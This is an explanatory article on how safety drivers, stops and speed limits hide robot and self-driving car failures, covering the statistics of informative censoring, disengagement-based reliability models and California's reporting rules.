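# How safety drivers, emergency stops and speed limits censor measured robot failures

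## Supervised robot testing and what an intervention hides

Supervised testing is the usual way to try out a machine that moves under its own control and could hurt someone. Developers of self-driving cars put a trained person behind the wheel. Factories fence off robot arms and fit them with stop buttons, and laboratories hang walking robots from a line that catches them when they fall. The person who watches the machine and can stop it is the safety operator (in a car, the safety driver). By preventing injuries, these protections also distort the test record. A failure that someone stops in time causes no injury or wreck, and often leaves no evidence of whether it would have caused one. A failure rate calculated from such a record therefore reflects the robot and its protections together.

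Supervised robot testing is like a driving lesson in a car with a second brake pedal for the instructor. Suppose a pupil takes thirty lessons without a crash, but the instructor brakes forty times. That record is almost no evidence of how the pupil would drive alone. Some of those forty times, the pupil was about to brake anyway. Others would have ended in a hard stop and a fright, and a few, perhaps, in a collision, but nobody can tell which were which.

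Teenagers were eight times more likely to have a collision or near miss in their first three months with a licence than in their last three on a learner's permit, according to *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license* (2018), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health. On the permit, their rates were similar to those of adults. The study followed the same 90 teenagers through both stages, as MedlinePlus Magazine's *Keeping teens safe behind the wheel* explains, so the increase does not come from comparing two different groups. One reason for it, according to Simons-Morton and Ehsani's *Learning to Drive Safely* (2016), is that supervisors control the driving conditions and influence the pupil by being in the car, which can "mask deficiencies in advanced driving skills". One such skill is anticipating and responding to hazards, which a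 supervising adult can do for the pupil. *HazAPP*, the protocol for a trial of parental driving instruction, attributes over 45% of novice drivers' crashes to a failure to do this.

Not all of the jump comes from mistakes the adult had been catching. The NIH release also reports that newly licensed teenagers were four times more likely to accelerate rapidly, brake suddenly or turn hard, so the adult had also been changing how they chose to drive. A robot's program ordinarily runs the same way whether or not anyone sits in the seat, so supervision mainly hides the mistakes that the safety driver catches.

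### From fault to harm

Suppose a robot arm is loading parts into a machine near a worker, and a position sensor in its elbow starts to give wrong readings. This fault hurts no one by itself, but the controller acts on the bad readings and swings the arm wide, which is the wrong action. If the worker's shoulder is in the arm's path, the situation is dangerous, though the worker may step back or the arm may narrowly miss. If the arm hits the worker, the result is harm, which can range from a bruise to death. The technical manual on industrial robots from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists component malfunctions, unexpected program changes and unexpected movements among the sources of contact injuries. In a car, the fault might be a camera system that misses a cyclist, and the wrong action might be a failure to slow down.

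Not every fault leads to a wrong action, and not every wrong action causes an injury, so the numbers of faults, wrong actions and injuries differ even when nobody intervenes. Protections deliberately interrupt this sequence at different points.

| Protection | What it does | Where it cuts the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | A person assumes control | At the wrong action, or earlier if the person expects one |
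| Emergency stop | A person halts the machine on seeing danger | At the wrong action or the dangerous situation |
| Protective stop | The machine's own safety system halts it, for example when someone enters a guarded zone | Before the dangerous situation, often with no wrong action at all |
| Cage | A fence keeps people out of reach | Between the wrong action and the dangerous situation |
| Tether | A line catches a robot that falls or strays | Between the wrong action and the impact |
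| Speed cap | The robot moves slowly | Between the dangerous situation and harm: more time to get away, and a weaker blow |
| Force cap | The robot cannot push or hit hard | At the last link: contact happens, injury does not |

A single workplace usually combines several of these. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company rules, requires both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop on every robot system. A person's position triggers a protective stop regardless of what the robot is doing. A count of protective stops may therefore measure foot traffic past the machine more than failures, whereas an emergency stop at least shows that someone was worried.

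OSHA's manual describes protections for a worker who has to be inside the fence while the robot is live, typically to program it. The worker holds a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or clenching the hand stops it. The robot's speed is also limited to 250 millimetres per second, slow enough for a person to get out of the way. Robots built to work beside people may be allowed to touch them. Their designers limit the force and pressure of contact by making the robot weak and light or by fitting sensors that slow or stop it. The guidance aims to set these limits low enough to avoid even pain.

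### Interventions, takeovers and disengagements

An intervention is any human or automatic action that interrupts the robot's own behaviour during a test, such as a takeover, a stop, a small correction, or a person grabbing a falling robot. A takeover is an intervention in which a person takes control. A disengagement is the end of a vehicle's autonomous mode, whether the system or the driver ended it. Legal definitions of disengagement are narrower.

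Drivers using driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while they watch the road, often begin to take over before the system disengages. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with these systems. They reviewed 6,206 of the takeovers by hand, all from times when the car was only keeping its lane or following another vehicle. Among those where the driver braked or steered, the driver's foot or hand started moving before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases. A log that records only the time of disengagement will therefore often show the intervention starting later than it did.

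A disengagement also does not imply that anything went wrong. In about 60% of the disengagements in the full collection, the driver switched the system off to turn, change lanes, or stop at a light or sign.

The share of disengagements that would have ended in a collision can depend heavily on which disengagements are counted. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites simulations by Google and its successor Waymo in which roughly 1 in 5 reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision without the human. Those simulations count a disengagement as manual only when the driver believes that immediate control is necessary to prevent danger. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts every exit from automated driving, for any reason, and finds simulated contact in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The years and the simulations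 differ too, but a good part of the gap must come from the counting rule.

### Failure rate, exposure, severity, censoring

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of opportunity to fail, measured in miles for a car, hours for a factory arm, or trials for a laboratory robot. Wang and Zhou have thousands of takeovers, but each clip covers only the twenty seconds around one, and they point out that estimating absolute takeover probabilities would require continuous driving data.

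Testing over too few miles is nearly as bad. Schwall and colleagues report that Waymo's cars had one collision in the 65,000 miles they drove around Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. If crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one per 2.6 million miles to one per 12,000 miles.

Severity is how much harm an event causes or would cause. Schwall and colleagues classify contacts from S0 to S3 by likelihood of injury, based on what the car collided with and the speed and geometry of the impact. They need this scale because they count every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

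The last term comes from medical statistics. Censoring occurs when observation ends before anyone has seen whether the event of interest happens. *Driver’s Licensure and Driving Outcomes Among Youths With Mood Disorders*, a study from New Jersey, measured the time from a young person's licence to their first police-reported crash, and stopped following each driver at death, when the licence expired or when the study ended. Drivers who had not crashed by the closing date are censored, because the researchers know how many months they went without a crash but not what happened later. This does little harm, since the study's closing date has nothing to do with how anyone drives. Standard methods use the crash-free months without filling in what happened afterwards.

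A takeover also ends the observation, but unlike a scheduled end to the study, it happens because the safety driver thinks a crash is near. Observation therefore stops just when crashes would have been most likely. This is called informative censoring, and it makes the standard methods give wrong results, because they assume that subjects who drop out are like those who stay in.

Wang and Zhou face a small version of this problem. They estimate how quickly a conflict with the vehicle ahead resolves after a takeover, but they have to stop measuring whenever the sensors lose that vehicle. They assume that these losses are unrelated to the conflict, and concede that this may be false.

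### Hidden outcomes and hidden severity

A takeover, a stop or a fence ends the sequence of events early, so nobody sees whether harm would have followed. A cap on speed or force lets the events run to their end but hides how severe the harm would have been. A robot arm may still hit a person's shoulder, for example, but at a speed or force chosen in advance so that the blow does little damage.

Operator intervention and reduced speed can both appear in a single robotics paper. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms on human demonstrations to arrange cups, toss objects into bins, fold a sweater and wash a dish. An operator supervised every trial and ended it immediately if they judged that the robot was "about to perform dangerous actions", so the record of a stopped trial reflects the operator's forecast. In four of the five set-ups, the robot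 also moved at half the speed of the demonstrations (tossing ran at full speed). The paper gives no safety reason for this, and there may be none. Even so, kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm that bumped into something at half speed had a quarter of the energy it would have had at the demonstration's speed.

The same safeguard can hide both severity and outcomes. OSHA's speed limit of 250 millimetres per second hides severity by softening a blow, but it can also hide outcomes, since its stated purpose is to let people avoid contact. A tether hides how hard a walking robot would have landed and, if it catches the robot early, whether the robot would have recovered its balance.

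After a takeover, the record continues with a human driving. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They calculated the time to collision, which is the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed. In 78.5% of these events, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average curve reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover. A crash within that second or so might well be recorded as occurring under manual control, although the approach began under automation. The system might equally have braked in time if left alone. Wang and Zhou say their observations do not show how the conflict would have developed if the system had stayed on.

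Counting every intervention as a failure can overstate how often the robot fails, because some interventions come from nervous operators or planned exits. Counting only actual harm can understate it, because operators sometimes react in time to prevent the harm. Some failures appear in neither count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that disengagement data probably under-represent the failures of individual sensors, because a failure may go unreported if another part of the system compensates for it or nobody notices it.

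### Why the protections stay

Robot tests still need these protections, because removing them would give cleaner data only by letting people get hurt. A safety driver who sees a child step off the kerb cannot wait to find out whether the car will brake, and the child never agreed to take part in a test.

Workplace law is much the same. American employers must legally keep the workplace safe, and OSHA's manual refers its inspectors to the federal rules on machine guarding. The agency can also cite an employer under the General Duty Clause, a broad obligation to keep work free of recognised serious hazards. A barrier can itself become part of the hazard. In one case from OSHA's training slides, a robot pinned an employee against a guardrail during an automatic cycle.

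Waymo's overview of its safety methods (2020) describes the onboard operator as a "risk mitigation". In a new area, people first drive the cars manually, then the system drives with an operator aboard. Driverless operation, with no person expected to take over, begins only after a readiness review. MedlinePlus Magazine similarly suggests that teenage drivers might do better if adults withdrew gradually over the first licensed months. Someone has to decide when the supervisor can leave, and much of the road evidence for that decision comes from miles driven with the supervisor still in the car. Schwall and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge that what happens to a car with an operator aboard "may not reflect" what would have happened without one.

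## Why stopped failures distort failure rates

Imagine a fleet of self-driving cars that covers a million miles with safety drivers aboard. The cars have one collision, and the drivers take over 200 times. Now imagine running each of those 200 moments again with nobody in the driver's seat. Some of the reruns would end in a collision and the rest would not. Call the share that would q. Without its safety drivers, the fleet would have had its one collision plus another 200 × q. Dividing everything by the miles gives a general rule:

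harm rate without supervision = observed harm rate + (takeover rate × q)

The test record contains the observed harm rate and the takeover rate but not q, and the answer depends almost entirely on q.

| q | Hidden collisions | Collisions per million miles without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 200 | 201 |

If q, the share of takeovers that prevented a collision, is 0.5%, the true collision rate is twice the observed rate. If q is 5%, the true rate is eleven times the observed rate, even though 19 in 20 takeovers were unnecessary.

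The rule assumes that the car drives the same way whether or not anyone is in the seat, and that the observed collision would have happened anyway. Both assumptions can fail. A safety driver who brakes hard may cause a rear-end collision that the car alone would have avoided. A takeover can also come too late, so the same event appears in both counts. Two of the actual contacts that Schwall and colleagues list happened after the operator had disengaged, and in their simulations both were moderately more severe without the disengagement. They count each of these once, with its simulated severity.

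The ratio of accidents to disengagements is easily mistaken for q, but it counts accidents that happened, whereas q concerns accidents that did not. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) repeats a published figure of one accident for every 178 disengagements, or about 0.6%. In the imaginary fleet, the same ratio is 1 to 200 in every row of the table. An estimate of q has to come from another source, usually simulation. For example, Schwall and colleagues' 27 simulated contacts add about 4.4 per million miles to the roughly 3.3 per million that occurred.

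### Right censoring and the Kaplan-Meier estimator

Medical statisticians have standard methods for censored observations, which might also work for takeovers. If a safety driver takes over at mile 30, we know only that the car's first collision on its own would have come after mile 30. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* calls this right censoring.

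Statisticians use the term "competing risks" when either of two events can end an observation and only the earlier one is seen. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, traces the problem to Bernoulli's attempt in 1760 to separate the risk of dying of smallpox from other causes of death. In the modern version, every drive has two hypothetical mileages, one at which the car would collide and one at which the driver would take over. The log records the smaller mileage and which of the two events occurred.

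The standard tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, published in 1958. Suppose ten cars each set out on a 100-mile drive, and each drive ends at its first collision or takeover. The estimator goes through the drives in order of mileage. At each collision, it calculates the share of the cars still driving that got past that point, and it multiplies these shares together.

| Mile | What happens | Cars still driving just before | Share that gets past | Estimated chance of no collision so far |
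|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 | Four takeovers | 10, falling to 7 | All | 100% |
| 50 | A collision | 6 | 5 in 6 | 83% |
| 60 and 70 | Two takeovers | 5, then 4 | All | 83% |
| 80 | A collision | 3 | 2 in 3 | 56% |
| 100 | Two cars finish | 2 | All | 56% |

So the estimated chance of a collision within 100 miles is 44%. A takeover doesn't lower the running estimate, but it leaves fewer cars still driving, so each later collision counts for more. The method assumes that a car whose driver took over at mile 30 would have had the same chance of a collision from then on as the cars that kept going.

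Informative censoring breaks this assumption. If a lorry was edging into the lane at mile 30, the car was much more likely than the other cars to fail in the next hundred yards, but the method assigns it the average risk.

The same problem arises in maintenance. A crew that hears a pump rattling will replace it before it breaks, so the pumps the crew removes are not a random sample. Lindqvist calls the assumption of independence "clearly unreasonable" here, because the crew probably knows something about the component's condition and uses that knowledge to prevent failures.

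Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, calculated how large the error can be. They imagined a population split into five equal groups with death rates from 1 to 5, where people dropped out of the study at a rate proportional to their risk. When true survival had fallen to 20%, the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 31%. When the safest people dropped out fastest instead, the estimate was about 9%. For cars, the five groups could be five kinds of road, with more takeovers on the more dangerous ones.

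In medicine, Slud and Rubinstein found serious errors only where censoring was both heavy and strongly linked to risk. In real prostate cancer data, the ordinary estimate hardly differed from one that adjusted for the patients' recorded risk factors. Supervised driving meets both conditions to an extreme degree. In the imaginary fleet, 200 of the 201 events are takeovers, and safety drivers are there to prevent collisions.

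In another example from Lindqvist, collisions and takeovers each occur at a constant observed rate, and collisions without supervision would also occur at a constant rate. The unsupervised rate can then be anything from the observed collision rate up to, but not including, the sum of the two observed rates. For the fleet, that means from 1 to just under 201 per million miles. Assuming independence gives 1, the most optimistic value in the range, because if takeovers came at random moments, a collision would almost never have been due in the next few seconds, and q would be practically zero.

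According to *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data*, competing-risks data identify the rate of each kind of event in the presence of the others. A test fleet's observed collision rate is therefore a correct measure of how often collisions happen with safety drivers aboard, but not of how often they would happen without them.

### Tsiatis's result

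More data would not settle whether collisions and takeovers are independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that a model with independent risks can exactly reproduce any pattern of events researchers observe. Models with dependent risks can reproduce it too. Even after a fleet had driven a billion miles, an analyst who believed its takeovers were unrelated to danger could still fit the record perfectly.

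Before Tsiatis's work, researchers who assumed independence sometimes took a good match between their model and the data as reassurance. Tsiatis points out that such a match does not confirm independence, since some independent model will always match the data.

He also gives an example with two causes of death, in which a person exposed only to the first would have a 37% chance of surviving to age 10 (the units are arbitrary). The usual calculation assumes that the two causes are independent. Even when done correctly, it puts this chance at about 14% for one strength of dependence and less than 1% for a stronger one. Here the error makes survival look worse than it is, but the data cannot show whether the error makes survival look better or worse. With takeovers the direction is fairly clear, but only because people know why safety drivers take over.

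### Bounds, sensitivity analysis and weighting

The most cautious option is to assume nothing about how the interrupted drives would have ended and calculate the lowest and highest possible chances of a collision. In the ten-car example, two cars collided and six had takeovers. If none of the six would have collided within the 100 miles, the chance of a collision is 20%. If all six would have, it is 80%. Slud and Rubinstein call such limits Peterson bounds. The lower bound is below the Kaplan-Meier figure of 44% because the interrupted cars may have been safer than the others. The constant rates in Lindqvist's example rule out that possibility, so independence gives the lowest possible value there.

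These bounds hold only if the developer counts collisions and takeovers honestly and the car drives the same way unsupervised. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. The bounds are usually too wide to guide a decision, as when a developer reports between 1 and 201 collisions per million miles.

Knowing the reasons for the takeovers narrows the range. If 150 of the 200 were planned exits, such as handing over at the end of a route, and could not have hidden a collision, the upper limit falls from 201 to 51. The rule then applies separately to each kind of takeover, with a separate q for each. This works only if someone recorded the reasons correctly.

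Sensitivity analysis tries a range of plausible values for the missing quantity, here q, the share of takeovers that would otherwise have been collisions. It is often more useful to start with an acceptable collision rate and calculate which values of q would meet it. Suppose a regulator would accept five collisions per million miles. If a fleet has one collision and 200 takeovers in a million miles, it meets that standard only if q is 2% or less. People can then debate whether 2% is believable, which is more useful than debating whether the fleet is "safe". Sensitivity analysis assumes that the true q lies within the chosen range, which cannot be checked from the collision and takeover records.

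Slud and Rubinstein developed a version of this for survival curves. The quantity missing from their data is the ratio of the risk of death at a given moment for a person who has left the study to the risk for a person still in it. If the ratio is 1, their method gives the Kaplan-Meier estimate. They tried it on 167 prostate cancer patients who had died of heart attacks, strokes or pulmonary embolisms, counting only heart attacks as the event of interest. At 51 months, the worst-case bounds on survival were 17% and 43%. Assuming that the ratio was between one half and two narrowed the bounds to 26% and 36%.

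Such a modest ratio is implausible for takeovers. Suppose q is 5% and the collisions would have come within a tenth of a mile. Just after a takeover, the risk would be about one collision per two miles, compared with one observed collision per million miles, a ratio of about 500,000. The ratio returns to an ordinary level a few seconds later, so using a single number for the whole drive makes little sense, which is a good reason to work with q directly.

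Weighting by the probability of censoring is meant to correct the sample instead. Suppose drivers interrupt four out of five drives in heavy rain but only one in five on dry roads. Each completed rainy drive then counts five times, to represent itself and the four that were interrupted, and each completed dry drive counts 1.25 times. Rain is no longer under-represented, and the estimate is right if rain was the only thing that made both takeovers and collisions more likely.

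That is a strong assumption. Among the rainy drives, the interrupted ones must have been no more dangerous than the others, and the same must hold for every other combination of recorded conditions. Slud and Rubinstein note that the data again can't reveal any dependence between stopping and failure that remains within such groups. A safety driver who takes over because a cyclist looks unsteady is reacting to something the log probably doesn't record. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that, for particular families of models, recorded conditions can overturn the result that Tsiatis proved, but the answer then depends on choosing the right family.

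Weighting also requires that some drives of every kind continue without interruption, and supervised testing violates this requirement by design. If safety drivers always take over when a child runs into the road, there are no uninterrupted cases of that kind to give more weight.

Lindqvist does describe a case in which the data are enough. A failing component gives some warning sign, and the crew notices it with a probability that doesn't depend on when the component would have failed. The failures the crew misses then give a fair sample of when all the failures would have happened. A safety driver who caught a fixed share of approaching collisions, and never took over otherwise, would meet this condition. A nervous driver who also took over needlessly would break it, because a drive that would have lasted longer before a collision gives more chances for a needless takeover.

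### Zero collisions and the rule of three

Developers would like to report no collisions. A well-known shortcut, the rule of three, applies when an event has not happened in n independent trials. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is then about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is more than 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without that complication can rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 1%.

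The 3 comes from finding the risk at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If each trial carries a risk p, the chance of n trials without an event is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. The same reasoning works for miles if collisions occur independently and at a steady rate, so a million miles without a collision gives an upper bound of about three collisions per million miles.

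But those are supervised miles, so the bound applies to the car and the safety driver together. If the drivers also took over 200 times and q were known to be 5%, the bound for the car alone would be about 13 collisions per million miles. Three of these allow for collisions that may be missing from the record by chance, and the other ten are collisions that the drivers prevented. More supervised miles would lower the three but not the ten, as long as takeovers continue at the same rate and with the same q.

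The rule of three also applies to the takeovers themselves. Suppose engineers pick 60 of the 200 at random, reconstruct each one perfectly and find that none would have ended in a collision. No events in 60 trials gives an upper bound on q of 3/60, or 5%, which allows up to ten hidden collisions per million miles. The engineers would have to show that none of the 200 would have ended in a collision before the original bound of three applied to the car on its own.

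### Reliability models for disengagements

Because collisions are rare, statisticians have often studied disengagements, which are more common. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses the reports that companies testing in California had to file with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The data cover December 2017 to November 2019 for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox.

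A collision can end a drive, but a test car can disengage repeatedly, so Hong and colleagues treat disengagements as recurrent events. Their model is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a rate that can change over time. The expected number of disengagements for a car on a given day is the company's rate per thousand miles at that date, multiplied by the distance the car drove that day in thousands of miles. The companies reported mileage only by month, so the model spreads it evenly over the days. For the rate, they tried three standard curves from software engineering, where failures usually become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and a more flexible curve that can bend several times.

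Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted a simpler model to the same data, with a steady monthly change in each company's rate. They also allowed for the monthly counts varying more than a Poisson process would produce. Yili Hong co-wrote both papers.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Rate per 1,000 miles | Trend in Hong and colleagues | Monthly change in Pan and colleagues |
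|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | 0.083 | Falling | −2.1%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | 0.120 | Falling | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | Falling steeply | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | Flat | +0.8%, not distinguishable from zero |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the reliability of self-driving cars improved overall during the two years. After accounting for mileage, they found no sign that some cars within a fleet disengaged more than others. The largest improvement they report is at Pony AI, but the early evidence for it is weak because every event in the first 200 days came from two cars that were driving very little. The later analysis by Pan and colleagues is also less favorable to Waymo. Waymo's rate appears to fall slightly, but the extra variation makes the uncertainty about as large as the trend, so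 they recommend continued monitoring rather than reporting progress.

These analyses of how often cars disengaged are sound, but they don't justify treating the disengagement rate as a measure of reliability. Hong and colleagues call the rate a proxy, and *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which describes a public collection of such data, treats it as representative of the reliability of the cars' AI systems. In terms of the rule at the start, a disengagement rate estimates the takeover rate, or whatever part of it a company has to report, and contains no information about q.

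Suppose the imaginary fleet halves its takeovers, from 200 to 100 per million miles. If the software has improved and q is still 5%, the hidden collisions fall from ten to five. But if the safety drivers have just become more relaxed and stopped taking over in harmless cases, the remaining 100 takeovers still include all ten dangerous ones, so q has doubled to 10% and the car is as dangerous as before. A reliability model would show the same improvement in both cases.

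A change of route could produce that curve too. Hong and colleagues had no data on speed, vehicle model or road type, and Pan and colleagues mention route mix and fleet changes as possible reasons for the uneven monthly counts. Pan and colleagues also describe disengagement as a "human-gated surrogate" that misses hazardous behaviour when nobody takes over. The disengagement rate is still useful for tracking how much work a company's safety drivers have, or for following one fleet whose routes and instructions stay the same, but it is much less useful for comparing companies.

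### The hard miles after a takeover

A takeover also changes what happens next. The safety driver steers around the obstacle, returns the car to the middle of a lane and switches the system back on when the road is calm. An unsupervised car would have to deal with the situation it had got itself into, where one mistake can lead to another. Pan and colleagues describe a simulator study in which researchers put errors into a car's detection and localisation software. Models that let an error in one part trigger errors in another fitted the results better than models that treated the parts separately. A safety driver who stops the first error may therefore also prevent several later ones that would have been recorded.

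The California rates count only autonomous miles, so they also leave out the miles that the human drives. Suppose each of the 200 takeovers happens at the start of roadworks, and the safety driver drives the half mile through them. This removes only 100 miles from a total of a million. But if the car alone would have had a collision every 20 miles in roadworks, it would have had five more collisions in those 100 miles. With q at 5%, this raises the unsupervised rate from 11 to about 16 collisions per million miles.

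q already includes these five only if the person estimating it looks far enough ahead. Schwall and colleagues simulate only the first seconds after a disengagement, which is long enough to see whether the car would have hit the first traffic cone but not whether it would have got through the roadworks.

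## Disengagement reports in California and what replaced them

The disengagement rates for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox in the last section come from annual reports that California used to require. From 2014 until the spring of 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how often their cars had disengaged. The DMV then replaced these reports with narrower counts, changing which takeovers are reported publicly.

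### What section 227.50 required

Not every disengagement went into the reports. Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, limited them to three situations:

- someone or something detected a failure of the autonomous technology;
- safe operation required the safety driver to disengage and take "immediate manual control";
- in a driverless car, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the technology.

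A safety driver who switched the system off at the end of a route did not have to report it. This exclusion matters a lot if test drivers resemble the motorists in Wang and Zhou's collection, whose disengagements were mostly routine.

For each disengagement, the company recorded the type of road, whether a driver was in the car, and who or what ended autonomous mode (the technology, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger). It also described the cause in plain language and gave each test car's monthly autonomous mileage. The report was due by 1 January and covered the twelve months to the end of November.

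The regulation did not require companies to report the car's speed, its distance from anything it might have hit, or what would probably have happened without the takeover. A reader could learn that a safety driver had taken over on a city street because of a cyclist, but not whether the cyclist was two metres away or fifty. The reports therefore gave the rate of urgent takeovers but almost no information for estimating q, the share of takeovers that prevented a collision.

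### The last annual figures

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 4,498,066 miles for the year before, of which 552,895 were driverless. The year before that, the total had also been over 9 million. The total probably halved and then doubled because the mix of companies and permits changed a lot, so a statewide disengagement rate would be hard to interpret.

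The figures for individual companies below come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*. The advocacy group, which opposes Uber's plans for robotaxis with Nuro's technology, transcribed the counts from the DMV's data and calculated the averages correctly. The last column restates those averages as rates.

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per million miles |
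|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 489 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1,549 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 52 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 16 |

The group claims in its headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without a human stepping in, but 646 miles is the average distance between disengagements. If disengagements came at random and at a steady rate, about a third of the stretches between them would have been longer than 700 miles.

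Nuro's disengagement rate more than tripled in a year. Its software may have become worse, or Nuro may have told its safety drivers to take over sooner. It may also have moved its cars to busier streets, since Uber hopes to start the robotaxi service in San Francisco in 2026. If 5% of the 2024 disengagements prevented a collision, safety drivers prevented about 24 collisions per million miles that year. The 2025 cars would be just as dangerous if that share had fallen to 1.6%, and the disengagement count does not show whether it fell.

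Even the 94-fold gap between Nuro's and Zoox's disengagement rates does not prove that their rates of hidden collisions differed. Both companies would have had 16 hidden collisions per million miles if every Zoox disengagement had prevented a collision and only about 1% of Nuro's had. That combination is unlikely, and so large a gap probably reflects a real difference in the cars, their routes or both. But the California DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

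### Discretion, routes and incentives

Which takeovers a company reported depended heavily on how it interpreted the word "requires". Suppose a van edges out of a side street and the safety driver takes over. One company might report this as a takeover that safe operation required. Another might study the recording, decide that the van was going to wait, and leave the takeover out. Section 227.50 did not mention simulation, so a company could also have replayed the drive in simulation, found no collision, and concluded that the takeover had been unnecessary.

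The Robot Report, a trade publication, objected to the 2023 figures because companies report their own numbers and some test on quieter roads, where fewer things go wrong. The field for road type helps only a little, because a "street" could be a suburban cul-de-sac or the middle of San Francisco.

The reports also left out a good deal of driving. Companies did not have to include tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation. They also did not have to include systems that a person must supervise all the time, which are those below Level 3 on SAE International's automation scale. Tesla reported no autonomous miles for 2018, although it was collecting data from customers' cars equipped with its Autopilot driver assistance, according to techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*.

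Companies also did not have to report disengagements on miles driven under a deployment permit, which they needed before they could charge for rides. A company that moved its easiest routes to its commercial service and kept testing on the harder ones would therefore report a higher disengagement rate, even if its cars had not changed.

A high disengagement count was bad publicity, as Nuro found, so companies had a reason to keep it low. They could do that by improving the software, but also by doing the difficult tests in Arizona, classifying doubtful takeovers as planned, or telling safety drivers to wait a little longer. Waiting is dangerous because it leaves the driver less room to brake. It is hard to show whether any company used these other methods, because the public files would not include the takeovers it avoided or left out. A missing report, by contrast, was easy to detect. According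 to The Robot Report, the DMV said it was suspending the permit of Pegasus Technology Holdings, which had not submitted one.

Still, the reports were valuable as the only standardised public measure of interventions. Every company with a testing permit had to file the same form, using the same definition of a disengagement, and anyone could read the results. Collisions are too rare to show much about a fleet that drives 150,000 miles a year, but 244 disengagements are enough to show that something has changed and to prompt questions. Hong and colleagues could not have fitted their reliability models without the reports. Many of the objections were reasons to add fields for speed, distance and road to the form rather than to stop counting disengagements.

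### The rules of April 2026

Under regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026, the main replacement for a disengagement is a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", or "system failure" for short. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking and watching the road, but not choosing the destination. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a system failure as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from "reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". The definition includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

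A company must report each time a safety driver responded to such a failure by taking over or by bringing the car to a stable stop. The table shows this report and the others for test vehicles.

| Report | What triggers it | Which tests | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A safety driver takes over, or stops the car, in response to a system failure | With a safety driver | Monthly, by the first business day on or after the 15th |
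| Hard braking | The automated system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and sheds at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Both kinds | Monthly, by the 30th |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car gets stuck in a travel lane | Driverless | Monthly, by the first business day on or after the 15th |
| Mileage | Each car's autonomous miles, listed separately for the two permits | Both kinds | Monthly, by the first business day on or after the 15th |
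| Crash | A crash that the federal reporting order covers | Both kinds | On the federal timetable |

For a system failure, the company reports the date, the time, the coordinates to four decimal places (about ten metres) and the cause. For an immobilisation, it also reports how long the car was stopped, who moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks. A company with nothing to report in a month has to say so, which makes it easier to tell a month without reportable events from a missing report.

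Commercial services report quarterly and don't have to report hard braking. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), crash reporting began immediately, monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The last annual disengagement reports only cover driving through the end of November 2025. Unless the DMV collected the missing data in some other way, almost nine months of takeovers will not appear in any regular report.

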